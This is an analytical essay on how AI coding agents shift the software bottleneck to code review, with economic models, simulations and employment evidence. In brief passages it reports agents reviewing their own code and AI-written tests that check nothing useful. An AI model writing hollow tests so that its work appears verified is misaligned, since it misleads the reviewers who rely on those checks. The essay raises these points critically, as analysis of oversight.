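Newman and colleagues' company is a good place to look for a benefit from AI review tools, because almost everyone there has them. 82% of all respondents had used AI for review themselves, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier.

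The researchers found that people who used AI for review, or who saw more AI comments, had no less trouble keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, with a weak correlation of 0.16. The interviews suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they are already overloaded. One developer built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that the tools made things worse.

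It doesn't show that the tools are useless either. Bots commented on nearly everybody's pull requests, so there were hardly any developers without AI review to compare with. Even if the bots saved every reviewer an hour a day, the comparison between heavy and light users could still show no difference. A better test would be to switch the bots off for some randomly chosen teams.

Among respondents, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster, 11% said slower, and 78% said it had made them better. Reviewers can work faster and still have trouble keeping up. If AI cuts the time for each review by 20% while the number of pull requests rises by 35.7%, total review time still rises by about 9% (0.8 × 1.357 = 1.086). People can also be wrong about how much time a tool saves them. And 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate after relying on AI.

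These views come from one company, and only 9% of those invited took part. Developers with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to answer. The company also encourages people to experiment with AI, so its results may not apply to a firm that has just bought its first review tool.

Jellyfish got a much more positive result when it experimented with an AI reviewer, Cursor's Bugbot, on 18 of its own engineers. The number of pull requests they produced more than doubled. Jellyfish says they shipped code differently rather than writing more of it. If the amount of code stayed the same, the average pull request must have shrunk by more than half. That might be an improvement, because small changes are easier to review, but it isn't twice as much finished work, and Jellyfish warns against reading it as a gain in productivity.

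### Matching the remedy to the cause

Newman and colleagues asked which changes to working practice, other than AI review, helped most. Respondents could pick two from those they had used or seen. The table gives some of the answers.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Picked it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
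| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Reviewers see only changes that are ready, with tests passing | 41% | 15% |
| The firm blocks very large pull requests | 18% | 11% |
| The firm assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

Size limits and extra reviewers tie at 11%, but fewer people were familiar with size limits, so fewer could vote for them. Among those familiar with each remedy, about six in ten picked size limits (11 ÷ 18) and roughly one in three picked extra people or hours (11 ÷ 31). These votes are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether reviews at the company became faster or caught more faults.

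Self-review works best, and it suits the problem of poor code well. An author who reads the agent's work before submitting it can fix the blank phone number herself, so her colleague doesn't have to comment on it and check the code again. Self-review also spreads the work more evenly, because every author can check her own code, while only three people at the firm can review the reminders.

In the rough model of review rounds, if self-review brought the share of rounds that end in a request for changes from 25% back down to 13%, reviewers would have about 14% fewer rounds to do (0.75 ÷ 0.87 = 0.86). They would still have 23% more pull requests than before agents, unless the extra reading led authors to submit fewer.

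A firm can have AI do part of this check. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that his team runs its own review agent before creating a pull request, and that he asks the AI the same questions afterwards to see whether the team really did so. The code's author, rather than the reviewer, then spends the time going through the AI's comments before the pull request.

Using the same agent to write and check the code is riskier. Kerner reports that 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. If the agent took "let each patient choose" to mean that the clinic chooses for each patient, it may make the same mistake when it reviews the code. The survey can't show how often this happens. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells a separate AI reviewer, so it has a reason to draw attention to agents that check their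 own work.

Asking authors to explain the purpose of a change is meant to address a different cause, which is that unwanted features and unexplained decisions now reach reviewers as working code. The same manager asks that each change come with a short plan giving the design and the reasons for it. A reviewer can then reject a bad idea after reading two paragraphs instead of 300 lines of code. The plan is much less useful if an agent writes it and the author never reads it.

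According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, large pull requests tire and confuse reviewers, so smaller ones should help them find faults. GitHub's *The executive's guide* also advises teams to keep changes small. But bigger pull requests probably didn't cause the slowdown in reviews at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Newman and colleagues' respondents did report more oversized pull requests, by 60% to 13%. Splitting a change can also add delay. If one senior engineer reviews code once a week, a feature split into three parts that depend on each other could take three weeks instead of one.

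Automated tests find some faults before anyone reviews a pull request, but they help only if reviewers wait for the results. According to O'Reilly, the success rate of CircleCI builds has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low. Returning failed code to its author before review would spare reviewers a good deal of wasted reading.

Passing tests can mislead, however, because agents often write the tests too. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had seen AI-written tests that checked nothing useful. If an agent misunderstood the issue, the test it writes will probably pass code based on the same misunderstanding. No test can establish whether clinics wanted the feature.

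In theory, firms can handle the extra volume by adding a few reviewers. In the simple queue from the discussion of review times, reviewers could handle ten pull requests a week and submissions rose from 6 to 7.4. Raising capacity by 14%, to 11.4, would return the average time to its original level. With 16% more rounds per pull request, capacity would have to rise by about 32%. Firms in the November version increased review labour by more than that, and reviews still got slower. Their pull requests also rose by more than in this example, but another likely reason is that the extra hours didn't always come from people who could review the waiting pull requests. For the engineer with one weekly reviewer, authorising a second person who knows the project would help more than hiring five people who don't.

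### Approval without a human

The most drastic remedy is to let software approve and merge code on its own, which removes the wait for a human reviewer, whatever its cause. Newman and colleagues describe widely differing views on this. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, a security group, require human review of every pull request.

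The danger depends on which changes skip review. In the earlier example, agents' 136 pull requests contain 54 faults and reviewers catch 93% of them, so about four get through. If a fifth of the pull requests skip human review and an automated check catches half of their faults, about eight get through, assuming those pull requests are as faulty as the rest. If the firm can choose changes with only a quarter of the usual fault rate to skip review, about five get through. Reviewers would then have a fifth fewer pull requests to check, and many firms would accept one extra fault in return if it were as minor as a misplaced button.

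Firms would need to count those faults, because a dashboard shows the same faster approvals whether reviewers have better tools or have stopped reading. Woodruff makes this point about merge-time targets and about models that approve other models' work, and warns that a firm may not find out which has happened until months later.

How much review a firm can safely automate also depends on what it makes. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can merge everything and fix what breaks. The dental-software firm could probably let software approve a new button colour, but a fault in the reminder code may go unnoticed until patients miss appointments.

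## A model of coding and review as linked steps

Chen and Stratton explain their results with a model in which coding and review depend on each other. The model builds on more than thirty years of economic research on how one weak step can hold back production.

### Tasks that need each other

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production as several tasks, where a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. The theory is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In the simplest version, a product works only if every task succeeds, so its chance of working is found by multiplying together each task's chance of success. If there are ten tasks and each succeeds 99% of the time, the product works about 90% of the time. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the product works only 60% of the time, and perfecting one task raises that only to 63%.

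Small differences in skill therefore lead to large differences in output and wages. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* adds that a firm can't replace one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones. Similarly, several reviewers who don't know the code seem unable to replace one who does.

Jones (2007) used similar reasoning in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* to explain why income per person in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest. Problems at any point in a chain of production can reduce output a lot, and they spread when firms buy from one another.

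Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. In their model, bottlenecks may limit growth while AI does only some tasks, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extended this work with data on the American economy. Their results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, more of one can't make up for less of another at all. Below one, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. Charles Jones likes to illustrate this with computers, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the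 power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti also estimated what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did. American private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (roughly, growth that doesn't come from using more labour or equipment) up to 2023. So most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks. If software firms are similar, they have more to gain in the long run from AI that can take over review than from AI that writes code even faster. The 87% is a rough figure, though, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

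Forecasters disagree about how much weak links will slow AI's effects. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), economists forecast much less growth than AI researchers do, largely because economists take bottlenecks more seriously. But much of the disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Its forecast is higher mainly because its author expects AI to take over the remaining tasks sooner.

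### How AI can make review the limit

In Chen and Stratton's model, coding produces an intermediate output, which then has to go through review. AI affects both coding productivity and the quality of that output. Either effect can make review a bottleneck and reduce pass-through.

Suppose reviewers at the dental-software firm have 100 hours a month, each round of review takes an hour, and 13% of rounds end with a request for changes. The reviewers can then approve up to 87 pull requests a month. The table shows what happens if agents raise the number of pull requests by 30%, make the code worse, or do both.

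| | Submitted per month | Share of rounds that end in a request for changes | Approved per month | Hours needed to approve all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 80 | 13% | 80 | 92 |
| More code, same quality | 104 | 13% | 87 | 120 |
| Same amount, worse code | 80 | 25% | 75 | 107 |
| More code, worse quality | 104 | 25% | 75 | 139 |

When engineers submit more code of the same quality, approvals rise by 9% and then stop because reviewers run out of hours. Approvals fall if engineers submit as much code as before but its quality drops. If they submit more code and it is worse, the firm approves fewer pull requests than it did without agents.

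If the only problem is the amount of code, the firm can solve it by adding 20 hours of review, which could probably come from the coding time that agents save. Each approved pull request would still need about 1.15 hours of review, as it did before agents, so the firm would get the full benefit of faster coding.

When the code is worse, each approved pull request needs 1.33 hours. Extra reviewers can clear the queue but can't bring that time back down. This is probably why Chen and Stratton write that, if the effect comes through code quality, relief would require better technology.

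Pipeline Mag argues that adding reviewers, or an AI reviewer, may target the wrong cause. In the example, though, 39 more hours of review would let the firm approve all 104 pull requests, even with the worse code. This would be expensive, and the firm would have to find people who know the code.

A firm can also improve the code that reaches its reviewers without waiting for better agents, by using self-review or giving agents only the kinds of task they do well. Both use up some of the time the firm saved.

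Code quality may not have fallen. Jellyfish wrote that quality "doesn't seem to be suffering" in the preliminary version of the study, though that version may have covered mostly assistants. If reviewers became stricter instead, the numbers in the table would be the same, but better agents wouldn't remove the extra rounds.

### Putting coding and review into a formula

Economists often describe tasks that need each other with a constant-elasticity formula. For coding and review, it can be written as

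Y = (0.5 C^r + 0.5 R^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is finished work, C is the amount of coding and R is the amount of review. All three equal 1 before the firm adopts agents. The two weights of 0.5 give coding and review equal importance. r sets how easily coding and review can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r).

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software production, which corresponds to r = −3. The equal weights are only for illustration, and this is not Chen and Stratton's calibration.

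If coding rises by 30% and review stays the same, C^r is 1.3^(−3), or about 0.455, and R^r is 1. Their average is about 0.728, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives about 1.11, so finished work rises by about 11%. If coding rises by 44%, finished work rises by about 14%. As coding grows without limit, C^r approaches zero and the result approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so finished work can't rise by more than about 26% unless review also improves.

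The 14% is very close to the 13.7% rise in resolved issues in the November version, but the match is mostly luck. If coding had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the formula would give 8%, and with 0.7 it would give 23%. The firms in the study also put considerably more labour into review rather than keeping it the same.

The elasticity matters much less for today's gains than for the long run. The table keeps the equal weights and holds review constant.

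| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in finished work with 30% more coding | With 44% more coding | With unlimited coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 18% | 100% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | no limit |

With 44% more coding, elasticities of 0.25 and 1 give increases in finished work that are only six percentage points apart. The November estimate for finished work is too uncertain to show which elasticity is right. But with unlimited coding, finished work could rise by at most 26% if the elasticity is 0.25, and without limit if it is 1. A firm's results so far are therefore a poor guide to how much it could eventually gain from agents.

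### The simulation to 2031

At the end of the November version, Chen and Stratton use their model to simulate the next five years. According to Woodruff, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%.

Woodruff doesn't describe the assumptions behind these results, but some can be inferred. A rise of 341.4% means output reaches about 4.4 times its starting level. In the formula above, and in many models like it, doubling both coding and review doubles output. If Chen and Stratton's model has this property, coding must also reach about 4.4 times its starting level, which takes growth of about 35% a year for five years. If coding grew 20% a year instead, output would rise 149%, and if it grew 50% a year, output would rise 659%. The 341.4% figure is therefore largely a forecast of how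 fast coding will improve.

The lower figure depends more on how important review is. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, raising coding to 4.4 times its starting level increases output by only about 25%. But with weights of 0.25 for review and 0.75 for coding, output rises by 57% and can never rise by more than 59%. That is close to Chen and Stratton's result, including the levelling off. Their model may produce this result differently, but these weights show roughly how much each assumption matters.

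| Coding by 2031 | Review by 2031 | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 times | no change | 57% |
| 2.5 times (20% a year) | no change | 50% |
| 7.6 times (50% a year) | no change | 58% |
| 4.4 times | fewer requests for changes (25% down to 13% of rounds) | 81% |
| 4.4 times | more requests for changes (25% up to 40% of rounds) | 26% |
| 4.4 times | 10% faster each year | 144% |
| 4.4 times | 4.4 times | 341% |

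If review doesn't change, it hardly matters how much faster coding gets. The quality of the code matters much more, because it determines how much the same reviewers can approve. If agents' code improved enough for requests for changes to return to their pre-agent level, output would rise by 81% instead of 57%, even if nobody reviewed any faster. If the code got worse as firms gave agents harder tasks, more than half of the gain would disappear. So a forecast that holds both the pace of review and the quality of AI constant could be too high or too low.

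Job roles also matter. Suppose each feature takes 51 hours of coding and 49 hours of review, and neither can replace the other. This is roughly the split after adoption if all the labour that left coding went into review. When coding becomes 4.4 times as fast, the 51 hours fall to about 12.

If the people who code can't review, the reviewers still need 49 hours for each feature and output doesn't rise. If they can, each feature takes about 61 hours of the team's time instead of 100, so the team can finish 65% more. That is slightly more than the 57.8% in the simulation, and it comes entirely from coders moving to review. A real firm's gain would be between these two, because only some of its coders know the relevant code well enough to review it.

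It also seems unlikely that review will stay at its present pace for five years. *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the chief executive of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, expects manual review could disappear within two years, with engineers instead setting the rules that agents have to follow. That is one executive's forecast, and the slow progress of AI review tools so far gives some reason to doubt it. But even a 10% yearly improvement in review raises the gain in the table from 57% to 144%.

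Firms can also raise output by reviewing less carefully. An MIT Sloan article about the economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a growing gap between how fast AI produces code and how fast people can verify it, and notes that the code often ships anyway. A firm that did this would avoid the lower scenario because its count of finished work would rise, but that count would leave out the faults that appeared later.

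The higher scenario has a different weakness. Coding and review aren't the only steps, because somebody still has to decide what to build. Jones (2026) makes the same point about research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that computers can invert a matrix extremely fast but people have to decide which one to invert.

Suppose deciding what to build has a weight of only 0.05 in the formula and doesn't get faster, while coding and review both become 4.4 times as fast. Output then rises by 154%, less than half the 341% rise the formula gives without that step. At the dental-software firm, agents could write and review twenty new kinds of reminder in a week, but the product manager would still have to ask the clinics whether they wanted any of them.

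For these reasons, 57.8% is probably too low if firms get even slightly better at review, and 341.4% is probably too high unless they speed up almost everything else too. The large gap between them is useful mainly for showing how much depends on review.

### Reorganising the work around AI

The formula uses a fixed order of work, in which people or agents write code and other people review it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a firm can also choose where people check the work and which steps belong to which job.

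In their model, AI can do several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person checks only the last result. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps, and the data scientist would check only the report. Adding a step to the chain adds no checking, but it makes the chain more likely to fail. Giving AI a step that a person does better can still make sense, because doing that step by hand would break the chain and require another check.

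An agent could similarly plan the text-message feature, write the code and write the tests. Suppose a person spends 20 minutes on each check and always catches a failure if there is one, and the agent must then redo the work that check covers. The table shows the average checking time for the whole feature.

| Chance that each step succeeds | A person checks every step | A person checks only the end |
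|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 80% | 75 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 95% | 63 minutes | 23 minutes |

Checking every step is better when the agent is unreliable, because a mistake in the plan ruins all the work that follows. Once each step succeeds more than about 58% of the time, a single check at the end takes less time. Improving the agent from 50% to 55% therefore saves a few minutes without changing how the firm works, while improving it from 55% to 60% lets the firm drop two of its three checks.

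Demirer, Horton and colleagues conclude that gains from better AI can be small for a long time and then jump when a firm reorganises. In the short run, their model holds jobs, skills and wages constant, and AI only reduces the time each step takes. In the long run, firms can redraw jobs around longer chains of steps and save time by handing work between people less often. A forecast based on how firms used agents in early 2026 could miss these later gains.

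However, the model assumes that the final check takes the same time no matter how much of the work AI has done. This is plausible for a short report but less so for code. A reviewer who sees only the finished text-message feature may have to reconstruct the plan before she can tell whether the code is right. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, agents took over more of the steps before review, and review then took longer. A longer chain could therefore move the work of checking to the end without reducing it much.

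Some evidence suggests that AI use follows this pattern. Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined American data on the tasks in each occupation with records of what people use Anthropic's AI for. They found that the steps AI does tend to be next to each other. Occupations whose AI-suited steps are scattered through the day use AI for fewer of them. AI is also more likely to do the same kind of step in occupations where it does the neighbouring steps. These results fit the theory, but a GPT model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation. The results also concern where people use AI rather than how much more they produce.

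Firms may also need help seeing how to reorganise. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised production around AI. The start-ups that were told found 44% more uses for it, mostly in product development and strategy. This suggests that many firms overlook useful changes, though a new use for AI may not lead to more finished work.

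Reorganising can also hurt a firm at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in American manufacturing with data for 2017 and 2021, and found that productivity and profits fell in the short run before rising in the longer term. Older businesses lost the most. Factories that used AI also built up more half-finished goods, much as software firms with agents may accumulate pull requests awaiting review. If software firms follow the same path, the early results understate the eventual benefits of agents. But software firms may adjust faster, because they can change their review rules in an afternoon, while a factory may have to buy robots and rearrange a production line.

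Cate (2026), in *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory*, describes this kind of adjustment at one software project, where AI agents produce about two pull requests an hour and the team releases around 50 a day. Some work kept stalling at about 80% complete, so Cate stopped adding new tasks and pushed the stalled ones through. Large features were a separate problem, so the team now writes a specification that a person reviews before the agents start, then splits the feature into smaller pieces. Cate expected November's output to be roughly double September's or October's. The agents were already writing code quickly, and the team changed how it planned and finished work. This is one engineer's account, with no comparison group.

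## Jobs and the mix of work

Chen and Stratton found no clear sign that firms had reduced the number of engineers they employed by March 2026, though a firm that needs fewer hours to write its code could do so. In the August version, neither assistants nor agents had a statistically significant effect on employment. The estimated effect of agents on a firm's total headcount, measured with LinkedIn data, was close to zero and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers active on Jellyfish was much less precise and ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

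### How many engineering jobs could have gone

A firm with 200 engineers could have lost 27 of them without contradicting the second estimate. Whether the LinkedIn estimate rules out a loss that big depends on how many other people work at the firm, because its limit is a 2.9% fall in total employment. If the firm employs 1,000 people, losing 27 engineers lowers total employment by 2.7%, which is just inside the limit. If it employs only 400, the limit is about 12 people, so the number of engineers could have fallen by no more than about 6%, provided the number of other staff didn't change. The LinkedIn estimate is therefore reassuring about engineers at firms that employ mostly engineers, but it is very weak evidence about engineers at a bank or a betting company.

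### Did engineers get different work?

Engineers' work could change even if they keep their jobs. In their earlier post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton considered whether engineers would use the time they saved for planning, defining projects and working with colleagues, or would get more coding to do.

The researchers used machine-made labels on 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms. The labels recorded the type of work and whether an issue needed technical, executive or collaborative skill. Executive skill meant planning, foresight and making decisions when things are unclear. The researchers defined "AI-exposed" work as coding that needs little knowledge of the company.

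Before firms adopted AI, 54% of a worker's monthly tasks were AI-exposed. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point. For an engineer with 20 tasks a month, that is one more AI-exposed task every five months.

The increase is tiny, but it is evidence against the hope that AI would move engineers to higher-level work. AI-exposed tasks were more likely than others to need technical skill and less likely to need executive or collaborative skill. Chen and Stratton concluded that the tools seem to increase demand for coding. They worried that engineers would get fewer chances to show the judgement that helps them win promotion.

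However, the researchers counted tasks, not hours. Suppose every task takes five hours before AI, so AI-exposed tasks take up 54% of an engineer's time. AI then cuts each of those tasks to four hours, and their share of the task count rises to 55%. They now take up about 49% of her time (220 of 445 hours for every 100 tasks). This leaves some room for planning, even though coding makes up a slightly larger share of her tasks.

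The analysis also covered only assistants, and agents may change an engineer's day in ways that Jira categories don't record. If an agent writes all the code for the text-message feature and the engineer spends the afternoon checking it, the feature is still a coding task in Jira. The shift from coding to review labour in the November version could therefore be large even if the mix of Jira issues changed little.

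### Where the saved time went

A firm's finished work equals the number of people it employs multiplied by the finished work per person. If agents save time, the firm can employ fewer people, finish more work, or let people spend the time on something else.

Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who spend 30% of their time coding, and agents cut the coding time for each feature by a third. That saves 10% of the engineers' time, or the equivalent of ten people.

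| What the firm does with the saved time | Engineers | Features per month |
|---|---|---|
| Employs fewer engineers | 90 | 100 |
| Builds more features | 100 | 111 |
| Puts the time into other activities | 100 | 100 |

The August version can't rule out any of these. A 10% fall in engineers is within the limit of 13.8%, and an 11% rise in finished work is within the limit of 12%. But Chen and Stratton found no clear change in either, so the last row is the most natural reading of their results. Some of the hours went to extra time on review.

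The November version fits a mixture of the last two rows. Coding labour fell by 22.7% while resolved issues rose by 13.7%, so each issue took about 32% less coding labour (0.773 ÷ 1.137 = 0.68). Review labour rose by 43.4%, so each issue took about 26% more of it (1.434 ÷ 1.137 = 1.26). If a typical feature used to need 30 hours of coding and 15 of review, it would now need about 20 and 19, a net saving of almost six hours. At this rate, a team could build 13.7% more features with the same headcount, because its total hours of coding and review would barely change.

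Some of the time may go into looking after the agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They spent time monitoring the agents and building tools to keep track of them. Anthropic makes these agents, so most firms are probably still far from this point.

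Employees may also use some of the time AI saves them for things other than work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on interviews at 58 American companies that use its model, Claude. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, an executive at one of them found that staff were reluctant to say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some employees at the fund's portfolio companies were working half days.

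If staff kept the time AI saves them for themselves, finished work and headcount would both stay the same. It's hard to know how common this is. Among the uses of AI whose results interviewees described, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut costs and only 1% gave employees more rest. But people who hide the time they save from their bosses may not tell an interviewer about it either.

Managers can't always turn a faster tool into more work per person. One company in the interviews introduced an AI tool for approving documents and hoped each reviewer would handle twice as many. Some reviewers could then finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Huxiu reports that managers had trouble persuading people to take on twice the workload and considered offering gift cards.

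### Less hiring, few layoffs

That company also planned to cut the next year's hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Two thirds of the companies in Anthropic's interviews said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two had laid people off because automation had eliminated their jobs, and five others had dismissed employees who refused to use AI.

Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that about a third of the reductions in hiring came from not replacing people who left. Most of the rest came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. Ten companies hired more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

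A cut in hiring changes headcount slowly, so these interviews may be consistent with Chen and Stratton's near-zero estimate for total employment. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people normally loses 100 a year and hires 150. After adopting agents, it hires 30 fewer a year, a reduction of a fifth. At the end of the first year it has 1,020 employees instead of 1,050, a gap of 2.9%. After six months the gap is about 1.5%, and its average over those six months is less than 1%. Many firms in the August version had used agents for less than a year, so the estimate could easily have missed a cut in hiring of this size.

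The LinkedIn count probably also misses many contractors, who tend to list the company that pays them rather than its client. Nine of the companies interviewed had reduced outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal work. One financial company had cut more than 100 overseas contractors in data and development. Contractors who write code in a client's GitHub account might appear in the Jellyfish count of engineers, but that count has a wide margin of error.

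Some jobs are never created. Six start-ups interviewed for the study estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many employees. Founders of AI start-ups are likely to think well of AI, so the figure is probably too high. But a start-up that has used agents from its first day has no "before" period, so a comparison of firms before and after adoption can't count the people it didn't hire.

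The interviews are much better evidence of how companies adjust than of how often they do. According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers chose companies for their range, from hedge funds to trucking companies, and did not claim that they were representative. Every company was an Anthropic customer. A manager who says "we hired less because of AI" is guessing what would have happened without it. Some of those companies may have slowed hiring because of weak sales and cited AI because it was a more flattering explanation.

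The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues covers a much broader set of firms and found much less change. More than 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8%, and lower employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These forecasts are roughly consistent, because 1.4% more output per person from 0.7% fewer people gives about 0.7% more output. Neither of Chen and Stratton's employment measures could detect a 0.7% fall in employment.

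The survey came out in February 2026 and covered the previous three years, when few firms had agents for most of the time. It also included firms of all kinds, many of which do little coding. So it doesn't contradict the Anthropic interviews as much as it seems to. A company can truthfully report that AI hasn't changed its employment, then decide a few months later to leave four vacancies unfilled.

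If firms without agents also hold back on hiring because they expect to need fewer engineers soon, a comparison between adopters and non-adopters would miss that effect, but national figures would include it. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) found that employment in programming-intensive occupations in the United States was still growing, but much more slowly than before the launch of ChatGPT. They also found that slowdowns in the industries where coders work did not explain the change. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology puts the slowdown at about three percentage points a year, compared with estimated growth without AI.

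A slowdown of three points a year would take almost five years to reduce the number of engineers by 13.8%, so Chen and Stratton's result for engineers doesn't rule it out. But agents can't have caused the early part of the slowdown. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, long before most firms could buy a coding agent, and the tools of that time could do only a small part of a programmer's job. Something else specific to programmers may have changed at about the same time.

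Firms have practical reasons to prefer slower hiring to layoffs. Layoffs require severance pay, damage morale, and remove experienced staff whose unwritten knowledge helps the firm use AI well. AI as Normal Technology points out that normal turnover will shrink a workforce within a few years anyway. Dismissing engineers who know the code would be especially damaging to a software firm that is short of people who can review it.

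Growth at firms that use AI can also hide losses in particular jobs. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that AI reduced demand for workers in exposed occupations, but that adopting firms became more productive and hired more people, so the overall effect on employment was modest. This explanation doesn't fit the firms in the August version very well, because a firm that finishes about as much work as before has little reason to expand. Headcount at these firms more likely stayed flat because agents had saved less time overall than one would expect from the increase in code, and because hiring cuts hadn't had time to show.

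### Junior engineers and future reviewers

A cut in hiring affects young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job. Research by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, using payroll data from the company ADP, shows weaker employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The number of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Neely notes that the researchers leave open how much of the gap AI caused.

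Neither of Chen and Stratton's employment estimates would show a shift from junior to senior engineers. If a junior engineer leaves the dental-software firm and a senior one replaces her, the firm employs as many people as before. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread, junior posts made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement. Chen and Stratton had expected almost the reverse, because their work on assistants suggested that firms would still need engineers to code and would not simply move towards senior staff and managers.

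Hiring senior engineers makes sense in the short run if code review limits a firm's output. Faisal reports that some companies in the Anthropic interviews moved staff to tasks that AI can't do, including code review. But today's reviewers learned to judge code by writing it, and the firm will need new reviewers in a few years. Suppose the dental-software firm has three people who know the reminder code, and one leaves every two years. Even if its agents write that code well, the firm will have nobody left who knows it after six years unless it hires juniors or trains other staff.

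One law firm in the interviews has tried to deal with the same problem. AI now writes first drafts of some of the firm's legal documents, so junior lawyers no longer learn by drafting them from scratch. Instead, the firm has them revise the AI's drafts with senior lawyers. A software firm could likewise have its juniors review agents' code with senior engineers.

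## Other studies that follow code through to release

Demirer and colleagues counted releases rather than Jira issues. They found far larger gains in code than Chen and Stratton did, but quite similar gains at the end of the process.

### Three generations of tools on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers, combining public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot. They compared three generations of tools:

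- autocomplete, which is what Copilot offered in 2022
- interactive agents, which edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves
- autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and hand back a pull request

Some products, including Claude Code and Codex, can work in either of the last two ways.

The researchers used Microsoft's records to determine when developers adopted Copilot. For other tools, they looked for traces on GitHub, such as a developer's first commit of an instruction file for Claude Code or first pull request from Codex.

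They then matched each adopter with a developer who had been about equally active exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because a developer in 2025 with no visible AI use might still have been pasting in code from a chatbot, which was less likely the year before. The matched developer also had to have a pull request on the corresponding day, because people often try new tools when they are busy. Otherwise, someone who started a big project and installed Claude Code in the same week would make Claude Code look more useful than it is. The weakness of this design is that anything else that made developers busier in 2025 than in 2024 could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

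The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

The paper's best-known figures are cumulative. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% with all three kinds of tool. With all three, the increase is only 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Eastwood still gave these figures in September.

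The totals are the sums of the columns (36 + 109 + 34 = 179). The autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so the 180% combines results from different people and is a rough estimate of what all three tools do together.

The 30% for releases is the sum of only two columns, because an autonomous agent can't publish a release by itself. But the interactive column also includes people who used autonomous agents, so its 20% may already include some of those agents' contribution.

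The figures for lines changed are the least useful. Even before they had agents, adopters changed an average of about 26,000 lines a week, which is more than anyone types by hand. The typical adopter changed between 1,000 and 2,000. A few people with huge generated files therefore strongly affect the average, even though the researchers capped the most extreme values.

### What the release figure leaves out

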